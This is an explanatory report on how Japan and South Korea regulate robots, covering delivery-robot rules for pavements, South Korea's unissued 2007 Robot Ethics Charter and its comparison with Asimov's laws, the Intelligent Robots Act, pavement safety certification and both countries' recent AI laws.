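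In 2019 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry brought companies and officials together in a council on robot deliveries, which discussed traffic rules, safety and public acceptance. Existing law put delivery robots in the same class as motorised bicycles, although some went no faster than walking pace. From July 2020 to November 2021 a National Police Agency panel reviewed the rules for these robots and for electric scooters. It recommended classifying new vehicles by top speed and size, according to the Cabinet Office. Parliament amended the Road Traffic Act in April 2022.

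### Delivery robots on the pavement

Japan has allowed qualifying robots to use public roads as "remotely operated small vehicles" since 1 April 2023. The main conditions, as METI summarises them, are close to those for electric wheelchairs.

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Size | At most 120 cm long, 70 cm wide and 120 cm high, not counting sensors, cameras and any headrest |
| Speed | Electric motor, unable to exceed 6 km/h |
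| Shape | No sharp projections that could injure a pedestrian |
| Emergency stop | A button in a contrasting colour, within easy reach from front and back, that stops the motor at once |
| Route | Pavement or roadside strip, otherwise normally the right-hand edge of the road; pedestrian signals apply |
| Notification | To the prefecture's public safety commission, the body that oversees its police, at least a week before the first journey |

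These conditions do not include a weight limit. A 50 kg robot moving at 6 km/h (1.67 metres per second) has about 69 joules of kinetic energy (½mv²). Many delivery robots can carry between 25 and 100 kg, and a 100 kg load would triple this robot's energy at the same speed to about 208 joules. The speed limit is useful, but the designer still has to consider what the loaded robot could do to a pedestrian.

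An operator notifying the commission must normally attach a certificate that the robot has passed a safety review by a suitable body. In practice this body is the Robot Delivery Association, which companies in the industry founded in February 2022. Its standard requires makers to assess risks and provide reliable brakes, collision avoidance and remote monitoring, according to a 2024 guide for operators by METI and NEDO. The industry therefore writes much of the technical detail and checks compliance through its own association.

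An operator must be able to drive the robot forwards and backwards, turn it and change its speed from a distance. A remote stop button alone does not qualify, according to Shimane Prefectural Police (2024). The robot may still brake or steer automatically to avoid a collision, since this counts as part of remote operation under the act. Under the association's guideline, firms should ensure that their operators have the necessary skills and set a suitable number of robots for each operator.

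One article of the act requires the *vehicle* to give way to pedestrians, which reads like a rule for the robot itself. But if a robot blocks someone's path, the police instruct the remote operator. The next article requires the operator to use the controls reliably and to move the robot at a speed and in a manner that do not endanger others.

Kagoshima Prefectural Police (2023) explain that officials considered a general ban unnecessary after the trials. Their remaining concern was that nobody responsible might be near the robot when something went wrong. The notification must therefore include the control room's address and contact details, and the operator must display the notification number on the robot. Police officers can stop or move a dangerous robot themselves in an emergency.

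The commission can also demand reports and send police to inspect the operator's premises. After a breach, it can order the operator to correct the problem and to take the robots off the road in the meantime. Tokyo's Public Safety Commission (2023) has published criteria for issuing these orders.

The same amendment treats driverless cars more strictly. Anyone who wants to run a driverless car service needs a permit, and before granting one, the commission must examine the operating plan and consult the transport ministry and the local mayor. The company must also appoint a supervisor, who can be responsible for several vehicles. The town of Eiheiji planned to have one supervisor watch three seven-seat carts, as Jiji Press reported in *自動運転「レベル4」解禁 自家用車は対象外* (2023).

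Developers of a robot that doesn't meet the definition of a remotely operated small vehicle can still ask the police for a road-use permit to test it on public roads, and the National Police Agency offers to discuss the plan with them beforehand. The Fukuoka zone opened a similar route, but this one isn't limited to a special zone.

### Proposals for a robot statute and the AI law of 2025

Weng thought such changes to existing laws were not enough, and in 2017 he proposed two new statutes. A Robot Safety Governance Act would extend machine safety rules to the design, manufacture, sale and use of advanced robots. A Humanoid Morality Act would define the proper relationship between people and robots, and let the state act against unethical uses of humanoids and of technology that merges people with machines.

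As evidence for the morality act, Weng describes a drunken man who kicked a Pepper, a sociable humanoid robot, in a SoftBank shop in Yokosuka. The robot moved more slowly afterwards. Japanese law treats a robot as property, so the man could not be guilty of injuring it. But Weng says prosecutors could have charged the man with damaging property or with obstructing business by damaging a computer, and SoftBank could have sued him for compensation. Existing law therefore protected the shop and its robot fairly well. It did not treat kicking a humanlike machine as worse than kicking a cash machine, and the case alone does not show that criminal law should.

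Weng was also wary of regulating too early. He compared robots to the steam-powered cars of nineteenth-century Britain, where the law required someone to walk ahead of the car with a red flag. Researchers he cited blame such laws for the British car industry falling behind those of Germany and France. He wanted robots tested in special zones first, so that lawmakers would know the risks before writing detailed rules. Neither of his proposed statutes became a bill.

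Japan has since passed a general law on AI, but not one on robots. The AI promotion act of May 2025 is mainly a framework for research and industrial policy. Companies that use AI have to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and offer guidance. The act contains no fines. It covers AI that controls robots as well as chatbots, but it sets no limits on force or speed and does not require an emergency stop. The AI Safety Institute's 2026 guide to evaluating AI robotics gives more specific advice, but it is not binding.

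The binding rules for humanoid robots are still mostly older ones about places such as pavements. Developers can operate a delivery robot on the pavement after notifying the authorities, but an adult-sized humanoid exceeds the 120 cm height limit for this, so its developers would need a road-use permit for a trial.

The fence rule may apply to humanoid robots in a factory. The workplace ordinance defines an industrial robot as a machine with a manipulator that moves automatically according to information in its memory. A humanoid's arms would probably meet this definition even if a trained AI model controlled them, because the machine has to store the model or the commands it produces. However, the definition excludes machines still under research and development, so a company testing a humanoid prototype on its production line might argue that the exclusion applies.

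## South Korea's Robot Ethics Charter of 2007

In March 2007, while METI was still drafting its safety guidelines in Japan, South Korea's industry ministry announced it would write a Robot Ethics Charter. The ministry, then called the Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy, produced a draft of seven short chapters. Most of the draft concerns how people should make and use robots, although newspapers abroad compared the charter to Asimov's laws. The ministry postponed the charter in 2008, and the government does not appear to have issued it since.

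### A robot in every home

South Korea's Ministry of Information and Communication predicted that every household would have a robot sometime between 2015 and 2020, according to BBC News' *Robotic age poses ethical dilemma* (2007). A government report also forecast that robots would routinely perform surgery by 2018. The prediction about households soon became a goal. McGee's *A Robot Code of Ethics* cites Park Hye-Young of the industry ministry's robot team as saying that the ministry hoped to see a robot in every home by those dates.

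The government was spending about $80 million a year on robot research and development, according to Reuters' *South Korean government outlines an ethical code that will protect robots* (2007). It had also chosen robotics as one of ten industries to drive the country's growth.

The Canadian law professor Ian Kerr thought these plans explained the charter better than any concern about intelligent machines. In *Minding The Machines*, Kerr (2007) wrote that South Korea wanted to create a market for domestic service robots because the markets for industrial and military robots were saturated. He also saw a social motive, since the country had the world's lowest birth rate and expected a shortage of workers, and robots could do housework and look after children and old people. Kerr wanted a debate on whether the birth rate was a problem, and whether robots were the right response to it, before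 anyone wrote rules for living with them.

The economic motive for the charter was public, and METI had similar reasons for its guidelines in Japan. This motive suggests that the South Korean ministry had little interest in rules that would slow down the industry, though it doesn't show that the charter's content was wrong.

### The announcement and the drafting group

The ministry planned guidelines for the makers and users of robots "as well as the robots themselves", according to the announcement that Kerr quotes. TechCentral.ie's *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter* (2007) lists the planned subjects as the development of robotics, its ethical boundaries, the ethics of users, and standards for rebuilding and destroying robots. Officials also wanted to keep robots under human control, prevent illegal uses and protect the data that robots collect. National Geographic News' *Robot Code of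 Ethics to Prevent Android Abuse, Protect Humans* (2007) adds two aims, that people should be able to identify and trace each robot and that makers should program ethical standards into it.

Park told reporters the ministry worried, for example, that some people might treat humanlike robots as their wives and that others might become addicted to robots, as internet users do to the online world. Both could happen even if the robot worked as its maker intended. METI's advisers, by contrast, had concentrated on collisions, falls and trapped fingers.

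The comparison with Asimov came partly from the ministry, since Park told reporters that the guidelines could reflect the Three Laws. The press was often more certain than she was. The New York Sun's *S. Korea Mulls Ethics Code For Robots* said the charter was likely to be modelled on Asimov's laws, which it called "a sort of Hippocratic oath for androids". *Robots face the law in South Korea* (2007), a news item in the journal *Industrial Robot*, announced rules "not for its citizens but for the robot population".

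Reports disagree about who wrote the charter. In March, BBC News described a team of five experts that included futurists and a science fiction writer. In May, Reuters described a task force of twelve scientists, doctors and psychologists. *Industrial Robot* also reported twelve, but its item shares so much wording with the Reuters story that it hardly counts as separate confirmation. The ministry most likely started with a small team and enlarged it by May, although the two reports may have counted different groups, such as authors and advisers.

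In March the ministry hoped to publish the charter by the end of the year, but by May it planned to put the charter online in early June and print it in elementary school textbooks. The drafters were still working on it that summer.

### The seven chapters of the draft

*Development Plan of Safety Management on Intelligent Robot* (Joo, 2011) sets out the draft's main content in Korean. Joo Il-yeob taught security studies at Joongbu University and wanted the government to regulate robots more strictly.

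| Chapter | Main content | Who must act on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal | Human-centred ethical rules, so that people and robots can live and prosper together | Nobody in particular |
| 2. Common principles | People and robots must respect the dignity of life and observe the ethics of information and engineering | People and robots |
| 3. Human ethics | People must judge and decide in a good way whenever they make or use robots | Makers and users |
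| 4. Robot ethics | A robot is an obedient friend, helper and companion, and must not injure people | The robot |
| 5. Manufacturers' ethics | Makers must build robots that protect human dignity, and must see to recycling and the protection of information | Makers |
| 6. Users' ethics | Users must respect robots as friends of human beings, and must not modify them illegally or misuse them | Users |
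| 7. Implementation | National and local government must take effective measures to put the charter into practice | Public authorities |

Only chapter 4 applies to robots alone. Chapter 2 also applies to them, but no robot in 2007 could understand the dignity of life, so in practice makers would have had to carry out the robots' share of that chapter too.

The makers' duty to protect information was far-sighted, because a household robot needs cameras or other sensors to find its way around, and these can record the family. But the chapter doesn't settle how long a maker may keep such recordings or who may see them. Chapter 3 is even vaguer, since two companies could make opposite decisions about the same robot and both believe they had made a good one.

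Chapter 6 has a similar weakness. It forbids *illegal* modification, so its effect depends on other laws. If no law bans owners from removing a robot's speed limiter, the chapter doesn't clearly ban it either.

The same chapter is the draft's closest match to the ban on "abuse of robots" that appeared in English-language reports. The Korean word in Joo's outline is *namyong*, which is also used for drug abuse and the abuse of power. It means improper or excessive use, and Korean has a different word for cruelty. The chapter could therefore cover an owner who uses a robot to spy on a neighbour, and perhaps one who becomes addicted to it, which was Park's concern. Kicking a robot fits the word less well, though it would conflict with respecting the robot as a friend.

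Joo's outline omits some of the aims announced in March. None of its seven chapters covers identifying or tracing a robot, which would help police find the owner after an accident. Japan later introduced such a rule for delivery robots, requiring operators to display a notification number.

The draft also contains little on safety. Hwang and Park (2020), in *The Threat of AI and Our Response*, compared seven South Korean ethics documents on AI and robots across fourteen topics. They found five of these topics in the 2007 draft: human dignity, the use of data, human control, limits on what the technology may be used for, and the division of responsibility. They found nothing in it about preparing for malfunctions and dangerous situations, which all six later documents covered. Their view that chapter 7 divides responsibility is generous, because in Joo's outline the chapter only tells public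 authorities to take measures and does not specify whether the maker, seller or owner is responsible when a household robot injures someone.

### How the draft compares with the Three Laws

Chapter 4 includes parts of Asimov's First and Second Laws: a robot must not injure people and must obey them. But it omits the First Law's ban on harm through inaction, so a care robot that let a patient fall out of bed would break Asimov's law but not chapter 4.

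The draft also lacks Asimov's order of priority. If a nurse ordered a robot to hold down a struggling patient, and doing so could break the patient's arm, Asimov's robot would have to refuse because the First Law outranks the Second. Chapter 4 requires obedience and forbids injury in the same sentence, so an engineer would have to decide which comes first, though most would surely choose to prevent the injury.

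The draft has no counterpart to Asimov's Third Law, although Reuters and others had expected it to give robots a duty to protect themselves. Under Chapter 6, users should instead treat the robot with respect. Asimov's laws have no counterpart to the draft's duties on information, recycling, modification and misuse. Those duties would make little sense in laws that bind only the robot, since people sell the recordings, scrap old machines or alter their programming.

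In a 2010 document that Joo summarises, South Korea's standards agency tried applying Asimov's Three Laws differently, by matching each law with measures that engineers could already take.

| Asimov's law | Corresponding design measures |
|---|---|
| First Law: protect people | Avoid collisions; limit speed; avoid sharp edges and gaps that trap fingers; prevent electric shocks |
| Second Law: obey people | Give the emergency stop priority; make the robot easy to operate and maintain |
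| Third Law: protect itself | Make the robot strong enough to survive knocks and falls; keep unauthorised users out of its system and network |

The agency turned Asimov's laws into a list of ordinary safety features, which made them much more practical. The designer makes the robot safe, a task Asimov gave to the robot's brain, and a tester can check the result by measuring the robot's speed or dropping it on the floor. Like METI's planned stop button, an emergency stop with priority also lets a person overrule the robot, which Asimov's Second Law does not always allow.

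South Korean accident records from the same period support this approach. Industrial robots killed 11 people in the country between 2002 and 2009, nine of them in manufacturing, according to figures Joo took from the national occupational safety agency. In all eight of the fatal accidents that Joo describes, a worker approached or entered the robot's working area, often to free a stuck part or find out why a machine had stopped. The causes included missing fences and a failure to cut the power. A charter forbidding robots to injure people would not have stopped an arm that could not detect the worker, but an interlocked gate might have prevented several of these deaths.

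### The exclusion of military robots

In 2006 South Korea unveiled a sentry robot armed with a machine gun, which was eventually to support troops on the border with North Korea. Kim Dae-won, a professor at Myongji University who spoke publicly for the charter, said that military robots would need separate rules because questions of legal liability might hinder manufacturers.

Without this exclusion, the charter would have contradicted the government's own weapons programme, because a robot built to shoot intruders cannot also follow a rule against injuring people. Kerr asked whether the sentry could reconcile Asimov's First and Second Laws without giving up its purpose. The exclusion let the drafters promise that robots would be friends and helpers, but the promise did not cover the only robots designed to kill.

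The exclusion is easy to miss because it does not appear in the seven chapters as Joo presents them. Hwang and Park, for instance, treat chapter 4 as a limit on the purposes of AI and conclude that South Korea's ethics documents respond fairly well to the threat of lethal AI weapons. They call it ironic that the country had been developing such a weapon since 2006, and suggest that this was possible because the documents are not compulsory. A simpler explanation, for the 2007 draft, is that it was never meant to apply to weapons.

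### Objections to the charter and the drafters' reply

Cheon Joon-suck, a student at Sogang University in Seoul, told Reuters that the charter would slow the development of advanced robots by setting limits before anyone had built them. His fellow student Kim Jae-jin disagreed. He thought films had taught people to expect technology to destroy the future, and that a code of ethics could reassure them.

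Kim Dae-won replied that the drafters wanted to help people and robots coexist and did not intend to restrict robotics. He regarded robot ethics as part of human ethics, as did the European researchers who had been working on "roboethics" since the early 2000s. Joo explains that these researchers used the word for the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots, not for a morality for the machines.

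This reply fits most of the draft but does not fully answer Cheon. Shim Hak-bong, the head of the ministry's robot team, had told Reuters that the government would define "the technical and ethical limit for developing robots". Rules about human conduct can restrict research as much as rules about machines, and if the ministry had meant what Shim said, it would have ruled out some projects. But the finished draft gave researchers little to fear, because it named no project or technology for them to give up.

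Manufacturers had almost the opposite complaint. Min Young-Gi, a manager at an association founded by robot makers, did not oppose a charter, but said the industry needed practical guidelines more than a broad, non-binding declaration. The ministry was already meeting that need with safety standards. These gave designers far more guidance than the charter on how to avoid injuring someone. In 2006 the ministry had issued two national standards for service robots, one of which covers risk assessment. In January 2008 it presented five more, on electrical safety, automatic charging, resistance to loads, resistance to drops and twisting, and the shape of the robot's body, including sharp edges and gaps that could trap a child's fingers.

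Others wanted the charter to do more for robots. Jong-Hwan Kim, a leading South Korean robotics researcher, argued that robots would have motivation and emotion, so people should look after them as they do their pets. The Independent's *Bill of Rights for abused robots* presented his view as part of a movement for robot rights and reported that critics dismissed such efforts as "technological correctness gone mad".

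Joo complained that the draft was written entirely from the human point of view. He wanted the government to consider whether future robots should have a right to life, own property and face punishment for crimes. He recalled that children had hit robot dogs developed in Japan when the robots malfunctioned, and suggested that more intelligent robot dogs might become angry and attack people. He assumed, without offering evidence, that a more capable machine would also resent being hit.

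Joo's other criticism, that the draft was far too weak to guarantee safety, is stronger. He pointed out that the country's robot legislation was mainly meant to promote the industry. Its main provision for controlling dangerous robots was a charter that did not yet exist and might not be enforceable.

### Postponement and later revisions

In 2008 the industry ministry, by then renamed the Ministry of Knowledge Economy, held South Korea's first workshop on the ethics of intelligent robots. Participants agreed that the industry needed research on ethics and that the government should balance technology with ethics. But they could not settle whether a robot was simply a machine or a new kind of being, how a charter would relate to existing moral rules, or how to account for different religions, cultures and social classes. They concluded that expert research and public agreement had to come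 first, and the ministry made the charter a medium- to long-term project.

The ministry did not need to answer all of these difficult questions to adopt most of the draft. For example, a duty to protect a family's recordings makes sense whether or not the robot is a new kind of being. The draft led to the wider debate by addressing robots alongside people and calling them friends. There might have been less argument at the workshop if the draft had contained only the chapters on makers, users and government.

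South Korea's robot law, from the same year, allows but does not require the government to issue a charter. In 2011 Joo wrote that the charter was still under discussion and urged the government to adopt one quickly so that South Korea could take the lead in international negotiations. In 2020 Hwang and Park still called the 2007 text a draft. The decree that accompanies the law still included an article on the content of a charter in the version published by the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2024).

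The English text of a purported South Korean robot ethics charter of 2012 circulates online, but it has no known official source. Hwang and Park's list of South Korean ethics documents contains nothing between the draft of March 2007 and a charter on algorithms that the internet company Kakao published in January 2018. A government robot charter from 2012 would have belonged on that list, so there is good reason not to treat the English text as South Korean law or policy.

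In 2019, Young Lim Choi and four colleagues presented a 2018 revision of the charter at a conference on robot ethics and standards in London. The revision was a proposal, and the government does not seem to have adopted it.

By then, South Korean ministries and companies were writing ethics documents about AI in general or particular uses of it. In December 2019, the transport ministry published guidelines for self-driving cars, with 29 articles that include rules on responsibility for accidents. Their narrower subject made it easier to be specific, because they could cover who should pay after a crash without first defining a robot.

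On 21 August 2026 South Korea's government issued its national *AI Ethics Principles* (2026), which several ministries prepared together. The principles set out common values for everyone who develops or uses AI. The seven principles hold users as well as developers responsible for ethical use, according to Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles* (2026). The 2007 draft also gave users duties. In their introduction, the ministries express concern that people may rely too heavily on AI and lose some of their autonomy, which is similar to Park's worry in 2007 about addiction to robots.

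## South Korea's Intelligent Robots Act and its amendments

In March 2008, a year after the industry ministry announced its ethics charter, South Korea enacted the *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act* (2008). The Act allows the government to issue a charter, but most of it is about building up the robot industry. It contained little about the safety of people near robots until November 2023, when an amendment allowed robots with a safety certificate to use pavements.

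### What counts as an intelligent robot

The Act defines an intelligent robot as a machine that senses its surroundings, judges the situation and "moves voluntarily". "Voluntarily" makes sense here only if it means that nobody directs each movement, though the word suggests a will. A robot vacuum cleaner probably qualifies, since it detects a chair leg, registers that it blocks the way and steers around it. An older factory arm that repeats a stored movement does not, because it moves in the same way whether or not someone is standing in front of it. A surgical robot does not qualify while a surgeon controls its every movement, nor does a chatbot, because it has no body.

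The definition sets no limit on size, speed or force. This matters little in a law that supports industry, because officials mainly need to know which companies they may help. But the definition is too broad for a safety rule, since it puts a toy robot dog in the same class as a delivery robot that weighs as much as a horse. When legislators later wrote rules for robots on pavements, they had to add a narrower category, the outdoor mobile robot.

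### A charter that the government may issue

Under the Act, the ethics charter is a code of conduct for "persons involved in the development, manufacture, and use of intelligent robots". It is meant to make sure that robots improve people's lives and to prevent harm that might come from their growing abilities. The Act's only example of such harm is "destruction of social order", for which there is no test comparable to measuring how hard a robot hits someone.

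The definition excludes duties for the robot itself. The 2007 draft had a chapter of such duties, including a duty not to injure people. The drafters would have had to rewrite that chapter as instructions to makers for it to fit the Act.

Under Article 18, the government "may enact and promulgate" the charter and "shall" take measures to spread it. The government therefore breaks no duty if it never issues a charter, because the duty to spread it applies only once one exists. Other parts of the Act are written as if the charter exists. Every five-year plan for the industry must cover putting it into practice, and a public body, the Korea Institute for Robot Industry Advancement (KIRIA), is responsible for implementing and publicising it.

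The Act's enforcement decree goes into more detail. The version that the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources published in 2024 has one article on the charter's content and another on the membership of a Robot Ethics Advisory Committee. Despite these provisions, the charter has never got beyond a draft.

In *A Tough Balancing Act*, the legal scholars Park, Cho and Lim (2024) give two explanations for the delay. The first is that most robots in South Korea worked in factories, so the public rarely met one. The second is that debates that might have been about robots became debates about AI. The first explanation fits the years just after 2007 better than the present, because by 2022 service robot sales had reached 982 billion won, about a quarter of combined industrial and service robot sales. The second has stronger evidence, since ministries and companies wrote one set of AI principles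 after another while the robot charter remained untouched.

### Five-year plans, investment companies and theme parks

The Act requires the government to draw up a basic plan every five years for developing and spreading robots, and the ministries concerned follow it with annual plans. The industry minister surveys robot companies every year. The government must also take measures to help disabled people, old people and people on low incomes benefit from robots.

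Investment companies and theme parks took up far more space, accounting for 21 of the 49 numbered articles in the text as amended to January 2016.

An intelligent robot investment company collected money from shareholders and invested it in the industry. It had to put at least half of its capital into robot businesses, and at least a tenth into projects such as developing new robots. Its borrowing could not exceed 30% of its capital. To reassure investors, the minister could authorise an agency to cover part of the company's losses in return for a fee.

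The theme parks, which the Act calls robotlands, are areas with exhibition halls and other facilities for showing and using robots. A mayor or provincial governor asks the minister to designate the area. The state may pay for the public facilities. The developer may compulsorily acquire land for them and charge visitors for admission.

The penalties in the 2016 text reflected the same priorities. Anyone who managed an investment company's money in breach of the investment rules faced up to five years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won. Anyone who opened a robot park before officials had confirmed its completion could face a year in prison. The Act had no penalty for making or operating a robot that injured someone.

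South Korea's Intelligent Robots Act contained detailed rules on investing in robots but no version of Asimov's First Law. This left less of a gap than it might seem, because other laws applied to injuries, such as the workplace rules that require fences around industrial robots. Other statutes also override the Act where they expressly provide otherwise.

The Act once had its own certification scheme. Companies could have a robot's quality certified and put a certification mark on the robot, and the authorities could cancel the certificate. In January 2016 the National Assembly, South Korea's parliament, removed the scheme and transferred existing certificates to the general law on industrial standards. Certification returned in 2023, this time for safety, and robots needed it before they could use the pavement.

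### An expiry date and a changed text

The Act was due to expire on 30 June 2018. Park and colleagues recount that, as that date approached, some researchers tried to win support for the charter and published their revised draft that year. The Assembly extended the Act by ten years, but the government still did not adopt a charter. The extension came late. The Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2025) lists only one amendment to the Act from the first half of 2018, dated 12 June.

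By October 2025 the Act looked rather different.

| Subject | Text of January 2016 | Text of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics charter | Article 18 | Article 18 |
| Investment companies | Articles 20 to 29-2 | Repealed |
| Robot theme parks | Articles 30 to 40 | Articles 30 to 40 |
| Scheme to cover damage caused by robots | None | Article 19-2 |
| Outdoor mobile robots | None | Articles 40-2 to 40-4, on safety certification, its revocation and compulsory insurance |

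The new articles on outdoor robots expire with the rest of the Act on 30 June 2028, so the legal basis for certifying these robots will lapse then unless the Assembly extends the Act again.

### How robots got onto the pavement

Delivery companies wanted robots because they were short of riders. According to the South Korean government's catalogue of smart-city technologies, delivery orders rose by 360,000 while the number of riders rose by only 1,000. The catalogue also presents robots as a way to reduce accidents, noting that 47% of food delivery workers had been in a traffic accident. Robots may reduce accidents among riders, but they also create a new risk for pedestrians on the same pavement, which the 47% figure does not measure.

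Until 2023, companies could test robots on public pavements only under special exemptions such as the regulatory sandbox, which lets firms test products that existing rules would forbid. Konkuk University in Seoul, for example, began a trial in 2021 and set up 15 indoor and outdoor delivery routes on its campus.

In August 2022, Yang Geum-hee, a member of the National Assembly, proposed giving safety-certified robots general access to pavements. According to Kim Bo-kyung's *Autonomous Driving Robot with Safety Approved for Sidewalk Passage*, her bill introduced the legal category of outdoor mobile robots. The Assembly adopted the bill on 16 May 2023, and it took effect on 17 November, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology laws. A change to the Road Traffic Act had taken effect on 19 October.

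Shin and Jeong reported in *Robots can now legally roam Korea's sidewalks* that a certified robot can have the status of a pedestrian under the new rules. It may use the pavement but may not jaywalk or cross on a red light. This status is a traffic category and gives the robot no rights of its own. The National Police Agency placed the duty of safe operation on the companies rather than on the robot, so they must make sure that it recognises a red light and stops.

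### The limits on weight and speed

A robot is eligible for certification if it weighs at most 500 kg and its top speed is at most 15 km/h. Both figures are generous. Japan holds its delivery robots to 6 km/h, and since kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, a robot at 15 km/h has 6.25 times the energy of the same robot at 6 km/h. A robot at both South Korean limits would have

½ × 500 × 4.17² ≈ 4,340 joules,

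about seven times as much as a 70 kg person running at the same speed.

These are only the outer limits for an application, and the certificate can hold a robot to less. The certificate for MobED Pro, a four-wheeled carrier from Hyundai Motor, is a good example. Shin (2026), in *HyundaiMotor's Robot Hits the Streets*, gives its main conditions:

- **Size and load:** 750 mm wide, with a maximum weight of 132.5 kg and a maximum payload of 49 kg.
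- **Speed:** at most 10 km/h, and at most 5.86 km/h on slopes.
- **Slopes:** no steeper than 10 degrees.
- **Crossings:** the robot may not use pedestrian crossings.
- **Supervision:** the robot must stay within the operator's line of sight, because its remote control works only over a short range.

At its maximum weight and speed, the robot has about 511 joules of kinetic energy. The lower speed limit for slopes reduces this to about 176 joules. A lower limit makes sense because gravity works against the brakes on the way down. If the brakes slow the robot by 3 metres per second every second on level ground, it stops from 10 km/h within about 1.3 metres. On a 10-degree descent, gravity offsets about 1.7 metres per second of that braking every second, so stopping from the same speed takes about 3 metres. From the slope limit of 5.86 km/h, it takes about 1 metre.

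The rule on crossings stems instead from Hyundai's application. An official at KIRIA, which issued the certificate on 22 June 2026, told Shin that the company had applied without the road-crossing tests. The certificate therefore permits only what Hyundai asked the examiners to assess. This is a sensible approach to a new machine, because a robot that copes well in a park may not cope with traffic.

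The conditions also make the robot much less useful. A delivery robot cannot travel far in a city if it cannot cross a road or leave its operator's sight. Shin expects the first MobED Pros to work in factories, on campuses and in parks and resorts, where staff can watch them. Two smaller companies, Newbility and Robotis, obtained the first certificates in 2024. Newbility's robot now delivers food in parts of Incheon and Seoul, and one from Robotis collects recycling and patrols a park.

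### Who certifies, who insures and what happens after a breach

The 2023 amendment allowed the industry minister to assess robots against a checklist and certify them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Bill amending Intelligent Robot Development and Promotion Act (Bill no. 2116941)*. The ministry sets the detailed procedures and standards in a separate notice, which the testing company TÜV Rheinland lists in *Procedures and Standards for Outdoor Mobile Robot Operation Safety Certification*. Officials can revise a notice more easily than a statute, which is useful while robots are changing quickly. However, this also means that the text the Assembly debated leaves out much of what pedestrians depend on.

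KIRIA's role is harder to defend because its two duties conflict. The Act created the institute to promote the robot industry, partly by supporting manufacturers and helping them sell abroad, but KIRIA now also decides whether their robots are safe enough for the pavement. That gives its examiners a reason to be lenient. KIRIA may well know more about robots than any other public body, and it limited MobED Pro's certificate to the uses that Hyundai had submitted for testing, but one such certificate is not enough to dispel the concern. The current Act provides at least some supervision through an article on reporting by the institute and inspection of it.

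Anyone who operates a certified robot must have insurance against the damage it may cause. South Korea imposed this requirement even though advisers to Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry had found in 2006 that insurers knew too little about robot accidents to set prices. It asked an industry body, the Korea Association of Robot Industry, to help bring affordable policies to the market by December 2023. The enforcement decree has separate articles on the duty to insure and on what the damage scheme covers.

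Compulsory insurance matters most when the operator is a start-up with little money, because an injured pedestrian may still be compensated. It does less to prevent injuries unless insurers charge more for robots with a bad safety record.

The Act provides for revoking a robot's certificate as a sanction. This may be more serious for a delivery company than a modest fine, since a robot without a certificate loses its pedestrian status and with it the general right to use the pavement. The Act's penalty chapter and the decree's criteria for administrative fines also remain in place.

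When the amendment took effect, 14 companies were testing outdoor robots in the sandbox, but only two were considering applying for certification by the end of the year, according to Shin and Jeong. The ministry had not yet appointed a certification body, so the low number is weak evidence of how hard the tests were.

### Bills that did not become law

Some members of the National Assembly wanted broader legislation than amendments to a promotion law. A bill for a Framework Act on Robotics reached the Assembly on 19 July 2017. In South Korea, a framework act sets out general aims for other laws and policies to follow. The Assembly never passed the bill, and it lapsed in May 2020 when the parliamentary term ended.

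Five other bills on AI and new technology from the same term ended the same way. Park and colleagues criticise the bills of that period as a group, saying that some had vague or conflicting aims, others lacked the provisions to achieve what they promised, and there were fears of conflict with existing laws. The last objection applied especially to a robot framework act, because the 2008 Act already covered robot policy and the charter. The 2008 Act had less than a year left to run when the bill appeared, and its extension in June 2018 probably made a new robot law seem less urgent.

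In the next term, the debate shifted to AI. A bill of July 2021 devoted nearly three-quarters of its text to developing and using AI, and required developers only to "endeavor" to make it trustworthy. A rival bill that November set specific duties for high-risk AI, which it defined by its effect on people's lives, safety and fundamental rights. A robot that lifts patients out of bed would have been an obvious candidate for that category. A third bill, in 2022, kept the category but required operators only to give notice. Park and colleagues describe South Korea's usual approach as "promote-first, regulate-later", and only the November bill clearly departed from it.

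Kim Woong of the People Power Party introduced the most radical proposal, a bill to make AI a subject of rights and duties, on 27 May 2024, two days before the Assembly's term ended. He knew it would fail, but he told Asia Economy, in *Feel Free to Copy*, that he had left it in the Assembly's records so that somebody could use it later.

*Textile waste, rights for electronic person* summarises what appears to be the same bill, which would have given AI legal personality as an "electronic person" and let investors trade shares in such persons on an exchange. In 2011, Joo Il-yeob had already asked whether robots might one day own property.

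Electronic personhood resembles the status of a company, which is also a legal person and whose shares people can trade. But legal personality alone would not have helped someone injured by a robot. The victim could collect compensation from an electronic person only if it had money, and its owners might have preferred to leave it with very little. The insurance duty of 2023 addresses this problem more directly by requiring the operator to arrange cover before anyone gets hurt.

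### The AI Framework Act

South Korea's general law on AI took effect on 22 January 2026. Its purpose is to protect people's rights and dignity, improve their lives and make the country more competitive, according to the Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal's *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025).

Whether the AI Basic Act applies to a robot depends on the robot's software. The Act defines AI as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning, perception and judgement. An AI system pursues given goals with some degree of autonomy and infers predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect "real and virtual environments". A delivery robot that recognises a child and decides to stop fits this definition well. A machine that stops whenever something presses its bumper may not, although it moves by itself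 and could count as an intelligent robot under the 2008 Act.

The two laws therefore cover some of the same machines, but not all. The pavement rules depend on the robot's weight, speed and certificate, so they would apply even to a robot with very simple software. The AI law applies to AI software, whether it runs in a robot or on a server.

In February 2026, Choi Eunseok of the People Power Party proposed amending the AI law to address jobs lost to AI and robots, as Asia Economy reported in *Choi Eunseok*. The amendment would require support for stable employment and training for people who have to change jobs. Job loss is outside the scope of the certification rules, which protect people whom a robot might run into.

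### The ethics principles of August 2026

The national *AI Ethics Principles* of August 2026 have their legal basis in Article 27 of the AI Framework Act. They revise standards from 2020, and the government collected 153 opinions on the revision, according to Money Today. The principles are expressly not binding and do not replace any law. They apply to AI in every field, and their examples of physical danger include a self-driving car that fails to recognise a person and AI-controlled industrial equipment that injures a worker.

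The part on human control is the most useful for robots. The ministries accept that people can no longer supervise every decision an AI system makes. They ask suppliers to define what the system is supposed to do and, where necessary, to give people a way to check, limit or stop it. A remote stop on a delivery robot would be one example. They also ask suppliers to set a minimum level of performance, determine the conditions under which the system meets it, and restrict its use to those conditions. MobED Pro's certificate sets legally binding limits of this kind, allowing the robot to climb slopes of up to 10 degrees but not to cross a road.

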